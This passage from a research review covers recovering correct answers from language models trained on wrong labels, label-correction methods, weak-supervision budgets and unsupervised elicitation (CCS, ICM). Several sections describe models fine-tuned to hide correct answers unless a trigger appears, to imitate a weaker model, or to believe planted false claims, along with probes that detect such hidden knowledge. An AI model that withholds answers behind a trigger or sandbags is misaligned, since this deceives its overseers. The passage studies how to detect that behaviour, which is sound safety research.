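Du and colleagues then applied the model's output step to its intermediate activations, to see which answer it would have produced at each layer. Just before the last layer, this gave the correct digit for about half of the mislabelled sums and the memorised wrong digit for about a tenth. After the last layer, it gave the wrong digit for almost all of them.

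Du and colleagues also trained a model on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer correctly, the model must first identify the mentor. When they removed the mentor's identity from the activations, the model also became worse at reproducing its memorised wrong answers. Memorisation therefore relied on the correct computation instead of replacing it. They caution that a much higher share of wrong labels would eventually destroy the model's ability to answer new questions.

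### Where the clean labels come from

Most of these methods need clean labels. Mallen and colleagues used correct answers to Alice's questions, Burns and colleagues trained their final probe on clean labels, and Kirichenko and colleagues needed examples for which they knew both the class and the misleading clue. These examples also had to be new, because reusing the training data worked less well.

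Ketha and Ramaswamy came closest to avoiding this requirement, since they built their subspaces from the noisy labels alone. However, they used clean test labels to identify the best layer, and their method relied on the errors being random. With Bob's labels, the most common label for a given kind of question can be wrong.

Clean labels for easy questions may not be enough either. Mallen and colleagues assumed that the model answers truthfully wherever people can check it, but they point out that a model might always use some other process, whose answers differ from the truth only on questions people cannot check. A probe could then learn that process instead of the truth.

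### Whether artificial errors are too shallow

Fine-tuning a model to give wrong answers when it sees "Bob" is a small change, and it might leave the original features unusually easy to recover. Mallen and colleagues found some support for this objection. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, the best method recovered 69% of the gap in the harder test, down from 76%, and difference in means recovered 57%, down from 68%. Most of the correct feature was still readable, but the training was brief and the task narrow.

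Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, make the same objection to artificially dishonest models and instead study errors that were not created for an experiment. Qwen3 models often make false statements about subjects the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen protests, but sometimes answer correctly. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements could detect these falsehoods. The probes were about as accurate as asking the model to judge its own answers, which came close to the judgement of an uncensored model.

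This is good evidence that the correct feature can survive commercial training. But the test favours questions that the models sometimes answer truthfully, so it is weaker evidence about facts that training may have removed entirely.

Some training makes the correct answer unreadable from a model's activations. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions and recorded the activations at the end of each option. Dingeto obtained a direction by averaging the difference in activations between the correct option and the wrong ones on questions the model could answer, then took the option that scored highest along this direction as the model's recognised answer.

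Dingeto trained a model to give wrong answers unless the prompt contained a trigger. On questions where the model hid the correct answer, a probe still recovered it 85% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30% on questions the model could not answer. Recovery was 63% for a model trained to imitate a weaker one. But it fell to the baseline after unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Further fine-tuning can restore some unlearned abilities, so the information may have remained in the weights in a form the probe could not detect.

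The result also depends on whether training changes only the model's answers or also its broader representation of the world. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model often used the false claim in related tasks and defended it when challenged.

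Linear probes often failed to distinguish these false claims from genuine knowledge inside the model, although they could still distinguish claims that contradicted basic facts, such as a false law of gravity. A probe for truth could therefore miss a plausible error that the training data repeated consistently and in many forms. This is more serious than Bob's mistakes because the model may no longer have a separate feature for the correct answer.

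### Clues in the prompt

A probe may also succeed by using clues in the text instead of the model's assessment of the answer. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues found that their probes for detecting ChatGPT's writing relied on punctuation. In the quirky models, the obvious clue is the name in the prompt. "Bob" indicates that the model will follow the wrong rule, but not whether the correct answer is yes or no, and the main probes' training data did not include that name. The name alone therefore cannot explain how the probes recovered up to 89% of the gap.

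This objection applies more strongly to the anomaly detector, because its task was to separate Bob's prompts from Alice's. If it responded only to untruthful answers, it should have performed poorly on the three datasets where the models behaved much the same for both names. AUC was lower on those datasets, but one of the best detectors still scored 0.88 on capitals, 0.83 on science questions and 0.79 on authors. The name itself, or some other effect of it, may have contributed to these scores.

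Wording matters less for probes trained with labels. Mallen and colleagues repeated the harder test on one model, Mistral 7B, with at least ten phrasings of each task. Logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 83% of the gap, compared with 87% for a single phrasing, while the two methods without labels recovered almost nothing. Every prompt still contained one of the two names. Mallen and colleagues recommend testing models that have learned from unreliable labels with nothing in the prompt to indicate which labels were wrong.

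<!-- Note for the editor: this section does not use "Linear probes rely on textual evidence". The research tool refused the paper's arXiv copy as "not to be used", and the researcher left the decision about its abstract to you. The objection is argued here from other sources; the paper's findings can be added if you clear it. -->

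## Choosing which labels to trust

Most of the methods in the previous section recover a correct answer from a model that has already learned wrong ones. It can be cheaper to first correct the suspicious labels or spend part of the budget on better ones. This requires evidence about which labels are right, and that evidence has to come from the model's features or from clean labels.

### A vote among neighbours

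Zhu, Dong and Liu (2022), in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, look for label errors without fitting anything to the noisy labels. They run each example through a pretrained network, such as CLIP for images or BERT for text, and find the $k$ examples with the most similar features. The example's own label and the labels of these $k$ neighbours each count as one vote. If the most common label differs from the example's own, the method flags the example as mislabelled.

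Suppose a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", and its ten nearest neighbours have seven "dog" labels, two "cat" and one "frog". Counting the photograph's own label, "dog" has seven votes, "cat" three and "frog" one, so the method flags the photograph and suggests "dog".

Suppose 1,000 examples from two classes have 30% of their labels flipped at random, and each example's ten neighbours share its true class. The method flags a wrong label if at least six of the ten neighbours have correct labels, which happens 85% of the time. It flags a correct label if at least six neighbours have wrong labels, which happens 4.7% of the time. It therefore flags about 255 of the 300 wrong labels and 33 of the 700 correct ones. Switching every flagged label leaves about 78 errors, made up of the 45 wrong labels the method missed and the 33 correct labels it switched, so the error rate falls from 30% to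 7.8%.

As Zhu, Dong and Liu state, this calculation assumes that neighbours usually belong to the same true class and that their labels are independent draws with the same error rates. Using more neighbours makes the vote more reliable, but the additional ones lie further away and are more likely to belong to another class.

This vote also fails when many similar examples share the same labeling error. If every husky is labeled "wolf", the method flags nothing. If only 60% of huskies are mislabeled, correction makes the labels worse. Out of 100 huskies, the method flags about 10 of the 60 wrong labels and 25 of the 40 correct ones, so switching the flagged labels raises the number of errors from 60 to about 75.

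Zhu, Dong and Liu also rank examples by how suspicious they are. They score each example by the share of votes for its own label, divided by the length of the vector of all the shares, and treat low scores as suspicious. Without the division, a correctly labelled but ambiguous example can score lower than a mislabelled one. In their illustration, the mislabelled example has 40% of the votes for its own label and 60% for another, while the ambiguous example has 34% for its own label and 33% for each of two others. Dividing gives 0.55 for the mislabelled example and 0.59 for the ambiguous one, which corrects the order. They then estimate how many labels in each class are wrong, using only the features and the noisy labels, and flag that many of the lowest-scoring examples.

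### Two later methods

*Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (Dang, Nguyen and Inoue, 2025) uses features from just before the final layer of a network trained on the noisy dataset. For each example, the method finds the most similar members of a small auxiliary set and counts how many have the same label. It then relabels the examples with the lowest counts, using the most common label among their neighbours. If the auxiliary set is labelled more carefully, this could in principle catch errors repeated throughout the noisy dataset. But the noisy labels also influence the features, and the argument for the method assumes that only about 5 to 10% of those labels are wrong.

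Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* that neighbour methods work poorly near the boundary between classes, where similar examples can correctly have different labels. Their method, CANOLA, uses a model's predictions instead. It trains one network on all the data and another on a growing set of examples that seem correctly labelled. Early in training, an example joins this set if the first network's prediction matches its label. Later, it joins only if both networks' predictions match. CANOLA uses the second network to estimate how often each class receives each wrong label, and accounts for these rates when it trains further on the full dataset. Once the training loss settles, it blends the network's predictions with the existing labels and repeats the process.

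Nguyen and colleagues tested CANOLA on six image and text datasets, most of them labelled by automatic annotation tools. On average, it removed about a quarter of the errors. The neighbour vote in the example above removed about three-quarters, but those errors were random and every neighbour had the right class. Automatic tools make mistakes that a network can learn. When the network learns one, its prediction matches the wrong label, so CANOLA treats the label as correct.

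### Dividing a budget between cheap and costly labels

One can buy fewer cheap labels and some clean ones instead of repairing the cheap ones. Mallen and Belrose studied this choice on yes-or-no language tasks, where a clean label cost \$1 and a weak label cost \$0.10. Qwen1.5 0.5B again supplied the weak labels for Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned Llama on the weak labels, then on the clean ones, and tried different ways of dividing each budget. The cost included the labels held out to decide when to stop training.

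The table gives the best average accuracy on three tasks and the share of weak labels in the best mixture. In the last column, two solved examples with weak labels also preceded each training example.

| Budget | Accuracy | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy with two solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$17 | 60% | 100% | 63% |
| \$65 | 70% | 100% | 75% |
| \$257 | 77% | 90% | 77% |
| \$1,025 | 82% | 30% | 84% |
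| \$4,097 | 87% | 0% | 88% |

Mallen and Belrose call the low-budget regime quantity-dominant. With \$17, someone can buy 170 weak labels or 17 clean ones, and the weak labels are more useful. In the mixed regime, the student has enough weak labels to learn most of what it can from them, so further money is better spent on clean ones. At \$257, a 90% share of weak labels is roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 clean ones, so about half the money is spent on clean labels. At \$1,025, almost all of the money is spent on clean labels. The quality-dominant regime begins when the budget buys enough clean labels to train the student almost fully, and weak labels no longer help.

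The boundaries depend on the models and the tasks. When a four-billion-parameter supervisor provided more accurate weak labels, the mixed regime was less pronounced because the weak labels did well by themselves. Larger students needed fewer clean labels. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 256 or 1,024 clean examples did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama 3 8B, but they brought out most of the knowledge in Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten examples, the minimum for OpenAI's fine-tuning service, though its earlier training as an assistant may have made the task easier.

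Mallen and Belrose's budgets leave out the 8,000 clean labels used to train the weak supervisor for each task, which would cost \$8,000 at their prices. Leaving out this cost is fair if the small model stands in for a cheap human annotator, but not if someone plans to train such a model to save money.

### Why a few clean labels can be enough

Fine-tuning on a few dozen or a few hundred questions often made the student answer unrelated questions correctly. Mallen and Belrose conclude that the student had already learned in pretraining roughly how to answer the questions, and that fine-tuning mainly caused it to output those answers.

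Choosing between features a model already has takes very few clean labels. Suppose a model has one feature for the truth and another for what the annotator would say, and they differ on 20% of examples. The annotator's feature will fit the weak labels better, however many weak labels there are. A single clean label on an example where the two features differ rules out the annotator's feature. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen clean labels include no such example is $0.8^n$, which is 11% for ten and 1.2% for twenty.

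The number grows slowly with the number of candidates. If 1,000 wrong features each differ from the truth on at least 20% of examples, the chance that any of them fits all $n$ clean labels is at most

$$1000 \times 0.8^{n},$$

which falls below 1% at $n = 52$. Real training does not choose from a list, and no feature may match the truth exactly, so these figures are optimistic. Features that differ from the truth on only 1% of examples would also take about twenty times as many labels to rule out.

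Mallen and Belrose found no clear benefit from requesting clean labels for the examples the student was least certain about after training on weak labels, although choosing examples carefully should help. With a budget of \$257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a gain no larger than the variation between training runs. It made no difference at the other budgets in the table.

### Learning when the weak supervisor is right

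In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a dataset with known answers to train a small neural network, called a trust function, to estimate the probability that a weak supervisor's answer is correct. The network's input is the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token of its answer. The researchers then use the network to score the supervisor's answers to new questions, and train the student only on the highest-scoring answers.

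The experiments covered three kinds of task. For multiple-choice questions, the trust function was trained on MMLU and selected labels for five other datasets. For mathematics, it was trained on easier problems than those it was then applied to. For chess, it was trained on some Lichess puzzles and selected labels for others. The table compares student models trained on equal numbers of examples.

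| Test | Student | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, five datasets | OLMo2-13B | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Multiple choice, five datasets | Qwen3-14B | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | Qwen3-4B | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
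| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

Trusted labels were better than random weak ones in every row, and often nearly as good as clean ones. Random weak labels made the Llama student worse than it had been before training (45.8%), while trusted labels improved it.

However, the multiple-choice results are probably too favourable. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report training on 100,000 MMLU questions, but MMLU itself has only about 16,000. MMLU comes with an additional training file of roughly 100,000 questions, which includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA, the sources of three of the five test datasets. The trust function was therefore probably trained on the correct answers to many of the questions used to test it. Its AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was between 0.996 and 1.000 on those three datasets, and between 0.69 and 0.85 on the other two, SciQ and SocialIQA.

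This overlap matters most for OLMo2-13B. Its average was 6.2 points higher with trusted labels than with random ones, and OpenBookQA alone accounts for 4.9 of those points. The method still worked on SciQ and SocialIQA, where overlap is unlikely, but even clean labels helped only slightly there. Across the eight students, trusted labels raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points on SciQ and 1.5 on SocialIQA, compared with 1.2 and 1.5 for clean labels.

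In chess, most of the advantage over clean labels came from which puzzles the trust function picked. About 95% of the selected moves matched the official answers. Replacing the rest with the official moves barely changed Qwen3-14B's accuracy, from 44.1% to 43.6%, which was still higher than the 39.9% it reached when trained on randomly chosen puzzles with clean labels. The selected puzzles were easier on average, but that did not explain the result for the larger students. Training Qwen3-14B on randomly chosen weak labels with the same mix of difficulties gave only 35.9%.

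A trust function needs a lot of clean data. In chess, its AUC was 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The chess supervisors also needed fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled puzzles before they could reliably produce a valid move. A trust function trained on chess was almost useless for multiple-choice questions, with an AUC of 0.56.

Someone also has to decide how many labels to keep. In the multiple-choice experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the correct answers to count how many weak labels were right, and kept that number, up to 2,000. As an alternative that could work in practice, they set a threshold using 3,000 labelled chess puzzles. If $n$ of these score above the threshold and a share $\hat r$ of their weak labels is wrong, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true error rate above that threshold is no higher than

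$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

They wanted an error rate below 10% with $\delta = 0.1$, and the rule kept about 474 of the 3,000 labels (16%). With that many labels the margin is 4.9 points, so at most about 5% of them could be wrong to meet the target. But the guarantee holds only for a threshold fixed in advance, and they had tried 3,000. Correcting for this raises the margin to 10.4 points, so the target can't be guaranteed at that threshold even if none of the kept labels are wrong. The error rate on other puzzles still stayed below 10%.

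### Choosing a supervisor by what the student inherits

A trust function assesses labels one at a time. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai instead ask which supervisors to use, and how much weight to give each, when the student is linear and the error is squared. Such a student inherits only the errors that its own features can express, so a less accurate supervisor can be the better choice. Suppose one supervisor has an error of 0.10, all of which the student can express, and another has an error of 0.30, of which the student can express 0.02. If the student can also express the truth, its error will be 0.10 with the first supervisor and 0.02 with the second.

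These shares cannot be determined from unlabelled data. In the two situations that Li and Cai proved indistinguishable without clean labels, the best weights for a pair of supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in one and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other. Any method that chooses the weights without clean labels therefore has an expected error at least 0.25 above the best possible in one of them.

A small number of clean labels is enough to choose well. For a linear student, training on a mixture of labels gives the same result as training one student per supervisor and mixing their predictions. The clean labels therefore only have to determine the weights in that mixture. With $m$ supervisors and $n$ clean labels, the expected squared error exceeds that of the best mixture by at most

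$$\frac{v^2 (m-1)}{n},$$

where $v^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared label for any input. If labels are coded as +1 and −1, $v^2$ is 1, so five supervisors and 200 clean labels give an excess of at most 0.02. The number of features in the student does not matter. The bound does assume that the researcher knows exactly how the students' predictions relate to one another, which takes plenty of unlabelled data.

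Li and Cai tested the theory only on synthetic data. In one constructed set of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions, but 0.34 when the errors had structure. Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy is this misleading in practice.

### Training on the clean labels directly

Many methods for weak labels use a clean validation set to choose settings or decide when to stop training. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) tests training on that set instead. On most of eight datasets, fine-tuning on the clean validation examples worked better than elaborate methods for learning from weak labels, often with only about ten examples per class. Simply training on the weak labels and then on the clean ones also removed most of the elaborate methods' advantage. The most useful clean labels were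 those that contradicted the weak ones, as the calculation with two competing features suggests.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) reply in *Stronger Than You Think* that the earlier datasets were too easy. They measured how many clean labels a model needs for training on those alone to match the best method that uses weak labels, including methods that train on weak labels and then clean ones. The number was below 200 on four of six older datasets, but above 1,000 on Banking77 (customer queries) and Amazon31 (product reviews). On Claude9 (clauses from terms of service), training on all 200 available clean labels alone was still about 5% behind.

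The two results conflict less than they seem to. Banking77 has 77 classes, so 1,000 labels is only about 13 per class. More than 90% of the Claude9 examples belong to one class, so 200 random labels would include fewer than 20 from the other eight classes together. Weak labels appear most valuable when there are many classes or some are rare. But the comparison does not count the 250 clean examples that Zhang and colleagues consulted while writing the rules for Amazon31's weak labels.

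Mallen and Belrose's experiment includes this baseline, since one option was to spend the whole budget on clean labels. That option was best at a budget of \$4,097 but not at the smaller budgets. This comparison doesn't count the 8,000 clean labels used to create the weak supervisor.

For multiple-choice questions and mathematics, *Trust Functions* does not include a comparison with a student trained directly on the clean labels that the trust function used, such as the labelled MATH problems. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead compare their method with training on clean labels from the target dataset, which they assume would be unavailable in practice. The labels used by the trust function come from a different dataset than the test questions, but they were still usable for the trust function.

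The chess results allow a rough version of the comparison, since all the puzzles come from one source. The clean-label students trained on 50,000 puzzles, as did the best trust function in the researchers' tests of data size. If the trust function in the main experiment also used 50,000, the clean-label students' results indicate how well students could have done by training directly on its clean labels. Training on trusted weak labels worked better than this for four of the five Qwen3 students, but worse for the fifth and for all three OLMo2 students. OLMo2-7B scored 52.9% with clean labels and 41.2% with trusted ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not try training students on trusted weak labels and then on the clean labels used to train the trust function, which might work better than either alone.

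Li and Cai do compare their method with clean labels alone, though only in theory. Let $R$ be the squared error of the best mixture, $\sigma^2$ the noise in the clean labels, $k$ the number of weights to estimate, and $d$ the effective number of features needed to learn the task from scratch. For normally distributed features that can express the truth, the expected errors are

$$\underbrace{R + \frac{(\sigma^2 + R)\,k}{n-k-1}}_{\text{weak supervisors and clean labels}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\text{at least } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}}_{\text{clean labels alone}}.$$

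With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $R = 0.1$, $k = 4$ and $d = 100$, for example, 200 clean labels give an error of 0.12 with the weak supervisors and at least 0.5 without them. The guaranteed advantage ends at about 960 clean labels, because more labels cannot reduce the error of the best mixture below 0.1. If the student already represents the right feature prominently, $d$ is smaller and the advantage ends sooner, at about 51 labels for $d = 10$. The comparison leaves out methods that reuse the clean labels to correct the chosen student's remaining errors. Such methods are close to the simple combination that did well in *Weaker Than You Think*.

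## Finding the feature without any labels

If labels only have to identify a feature that a model already has, other evidence might identify it just as well. Researchers have looked for this evidence in how true answers relate to one another. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and the correct answers to some questions help predict the correct answers to others.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

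*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which trains a linear probe on a model's frozen activations, using yes-or-no questions without their answers. The method relies on the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

Like the best probes on the quirky models, CCS uses contrast pairs, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the last word, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. The probe then converts the activations into $p^+$, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and $p^-$, the probability that the "No" text is true. Training minimises the average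 of

$$\underbrace{\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p^+, p^-\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the confidence term pushes one of the probabilities toward zero.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
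| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The probe's answer is the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$. This average is 0.85 in the top row, a fairly confident yes, and 0.15 in the next row, an equally confident no. Both rows have the same loss, so training cannot determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used test labels to choose the end with the higher accuracy. With 400 test questions, this choice gives a useless probe an expected score of about 52% instead of 50%.

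"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six language models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and story endings. The averages exclude one model that had already trained on nine of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Zero-shot prompting, or asking the model directly without examples, averaged 67.2% after the researchers balanced its answers between the two options. Logistic regression on the activations with clean labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between zero-shot prompting and logistic regression.

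The four-point gain depends heavily on one model, T5, which rose from 58.8% to 71.5%. Without T5, the average gain is less than two points, and CCS was slightly worse than zero-shot prompting for RoBERTa.

The direction carried over between tasks. Probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, so they had learned something more general than the sentiment of reviews. CCS also stayed accurate when a prompt began with wrongly answered questions, scoring 83.8% on UnifiedQA, a model whose zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. However, the wrong answers had little effect on most models, and correct answers in the same place had a similar effect to wrong ones, so UnifiedQA's drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than the errors in it.

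The logical conditions seem to have contributed little. Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences within the contrast pairs vary most. PCA doesn't use the logical conditions, yet it averaged 70.1% accuracy.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, rely mainly on how well answers predict one another. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a pretrained language model label a whole dataset $D$. It searches for labels with high mutual predictability,

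$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big),$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gives to label $y_i$ for example $x_i$ when its prompt contains all the other labelled examples. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.42. If it gives each of them 0.6, the sum is −2.04.

Suppose the dataset contains the claims "lying is more harmless than honesty" and "cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code", along with the reverse of each. Labelling these two false and their reverses true follows a concept that the model knows, so each label makes the others easier to predict. But labels that call every claim true are also easy to predict. ICM therefore counts the contradictions $\mathcal{I}(D)$, such as labels that make each of two replies better than the other, and maximises

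$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D),$$

where $\alpha$ is a weight that the researchers set to between 20 and 50.

There are too many possible labellings to try them all. ICM starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability. If this contradicts another label, ICM tries the consistent alternatives and picks the best. It keeps the change if the score $U$ rises. If the score falls by an amount $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls during the search. Keeping some of these changes lets the search move away from poor early labels. ICM has a 37% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 10 at the start, but only about a 0.04% chance after 1,000 steps. The model is then fine-tuned on the finished labels or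 given them as examples in its prompt.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models that learned from different labels, with CCS for comparison.

| Task | ICM's labels | Clean labels | GPT-4o's labels | One person's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | – | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | – | 63.0% |
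| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | – | 65.2% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | – | – |

ICM scored within about a point of clean labels on three tasks and beat ordinary human labels on Alpaca, where the test answers came from a majority vote of four people. On the blog task, the human annotators were right only 60% of the time.

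Anthropic lists long inputs as a limitation of ICM, because the labelled examples have to fit in one prompt. To apply the method to Claude 4 Sonnet, Wen and colleagues instead split the data into parts, fine-tuned on all but one part, and used the resulting model to relabel the remaining part. They labelled 5,000 pairs of replies this way, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train an assistant. Anthropic's own reward model scored this assistant about as highly as one trained with human labels. The ICM-trained assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. The ICM reward model was less accurate than one trained on 5,000 human labels, but 6% more accurate than one trained on 512.

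### How much of the result depends on coherence

Part of the TruthfulQA result came from clean labels. ICM's consistency check for that dataset required two answers to have the same label if their true labels matched, and different labels if they did not. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that this reveals a lot about the true labels. For example, one question asks for the largest European city that does not host a national government, and its wrong answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The check requires these four answers to share a label, so a model that can reject London will also reject the other three.

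Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples, and someone without clean labels would not have known when to stop.

Much simpler methods did nearly as well. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt recovered 53 to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and a prompt with many clean labels. Even with meaningless labels, examples show the model what the task is and how to answer. Bootstrapping, which uses the model's answers from one round as the prompt examples for the next, recovered 83 to 100% of the gap when combined with a check for contradictions.

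Clean labels gained an advantage over label-free methods with more data. When Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned on about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, clean labels raised accuracy by roughly another ten points, while label-free methods mostly gained nothing and some collapsed to near chance. Large sets of clean labels probably teach the model something new, which labels it generates itself cannot do.

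Coherence still seems to affect how useful labels are. Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with randomly corrupted labels of the same accuracy, and the model did substantially better with ICM's. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same when they used ICM to predict how people in particular countries or political groups would answer surveys. ICM's labels were as useful as real survey answers on two datasets (71.7% against 71.2%, and 81.9% against 81.0%). Equally accurate but less coherent labels scored about eight points lower on both.

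This reverses the pattern in the image and SciQ experiments, where random errors did less harm than systematic ones. One likely reason is that a prompt holds too few examples (160 for Alpaca) to average out random errors. Another is that ICM's mistakes come from the model itself, so they are often on questions the model would have answered wrongly anyway.

### Why consistency does not identify the truth

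Burns and colleagues justified CCS by arguing that few features besides truth would be consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy the condition perfectly. Let $h$ be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise, and consider a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$. Its loss is

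$$\big[h - (1-(1-h))\big]^2 + \min\{h, 1-h\}^2 = 0,$$

the lowest possible. This probe answers "yes" to every question that mentions an animal and "no" to all the others.

A further theorem shows that any probe, even an imperfect one, can be altered to give any other classifier's answers at the same loss. The altered probe replaces each probability $p$ with $1-p$ on the questions where the original probe and the classifier disagree. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency term is 0.01 for both pairs. Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected confidence term that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, because the original term rewards only those near 0 and would change.

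The theorems do not show that a linear probe can express every such classifier, or that training will find it. To learn the animal rule, a linear probe would need a feature that is high for "Yes" texts about animals and for "No" texts about everything else, and a model may have no such feature. The loss does not favor truth over the other features the model does have, so the result depends on which feature is most prominent.

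Farquhar and colleagues showed this happening in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Three label-free methods, CCS, PCA and clustering, could then no longer tell positive reviews from negative ones. PCA and clustering detected the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, depending on their random starting weights.

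Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the random word with a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The label-free probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review, though they note that the probes may only have detected whether the opinion and the proposed answer used the same word. In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted the answer Alice would give about a new company, while PCA and clustering mostly stayed accurate.

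Even ordinary changes in wording affected the results. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose when the prompt included instructions to interpret questions literally. Label-free probes on the quirky models were similarly sensitive to phrasing.

The proof applies only to CCS, and Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as a remedy for this weakness. But labels that match what people believe can also predict one another well and contain no contradictions, so ICM could produce the labels a human simulator would give. ICM also cannot find concepts that aren't salient. When Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems containing the word "sun" and asked Llama only which poem was better, ICM did no better than chance.

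### Tests with more realistic difficulties

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested label-free methods on data chosen to be difficult for such methods. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, in which people label only the questions they can answer reliably and hope that a method trained on those labels also works on harder questions. Earlier, a probe trained on Alice's easy questions had transferred fairly well to Bob's hard ones. In the 2026 tests, the easy set was much further from the real task because it consisted of statements about which of two numbers is larger.

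| Method | Labels | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | None | The model answers directly |
| Bootstrapped prompt | None | The model's earlier answers become examples in its prompt |
| CCS and PCA probes | None | As described above |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Easy set | Ordinary training on the number comparisons |
| Combined probe | Easy set | Training on the CCS loss for the real task and the ordinary loss for the easy set |
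| Ensemble | None or easy set | A weighted sum of 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions |

The researchers weighted the ensembles in two ways. In the label-free version, they added probes one at a time, reversing any that disagreed with the running total on at least half of the examples. In the other version, a probe's weight depended on its AUC on the easy set, so a probe with an AUC of 0.9 received about 55 times the weight of one at chance. For comparison, the researchers also used prompts and probes with clean labels for the real task. Instead of testing ICM itself, they used the bootstrapped prompt as a substitute that takes less compute.

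Canavan and colleagues first added misleading cues to GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution, one of which had a cue attached at random. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that agreement with the professor is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

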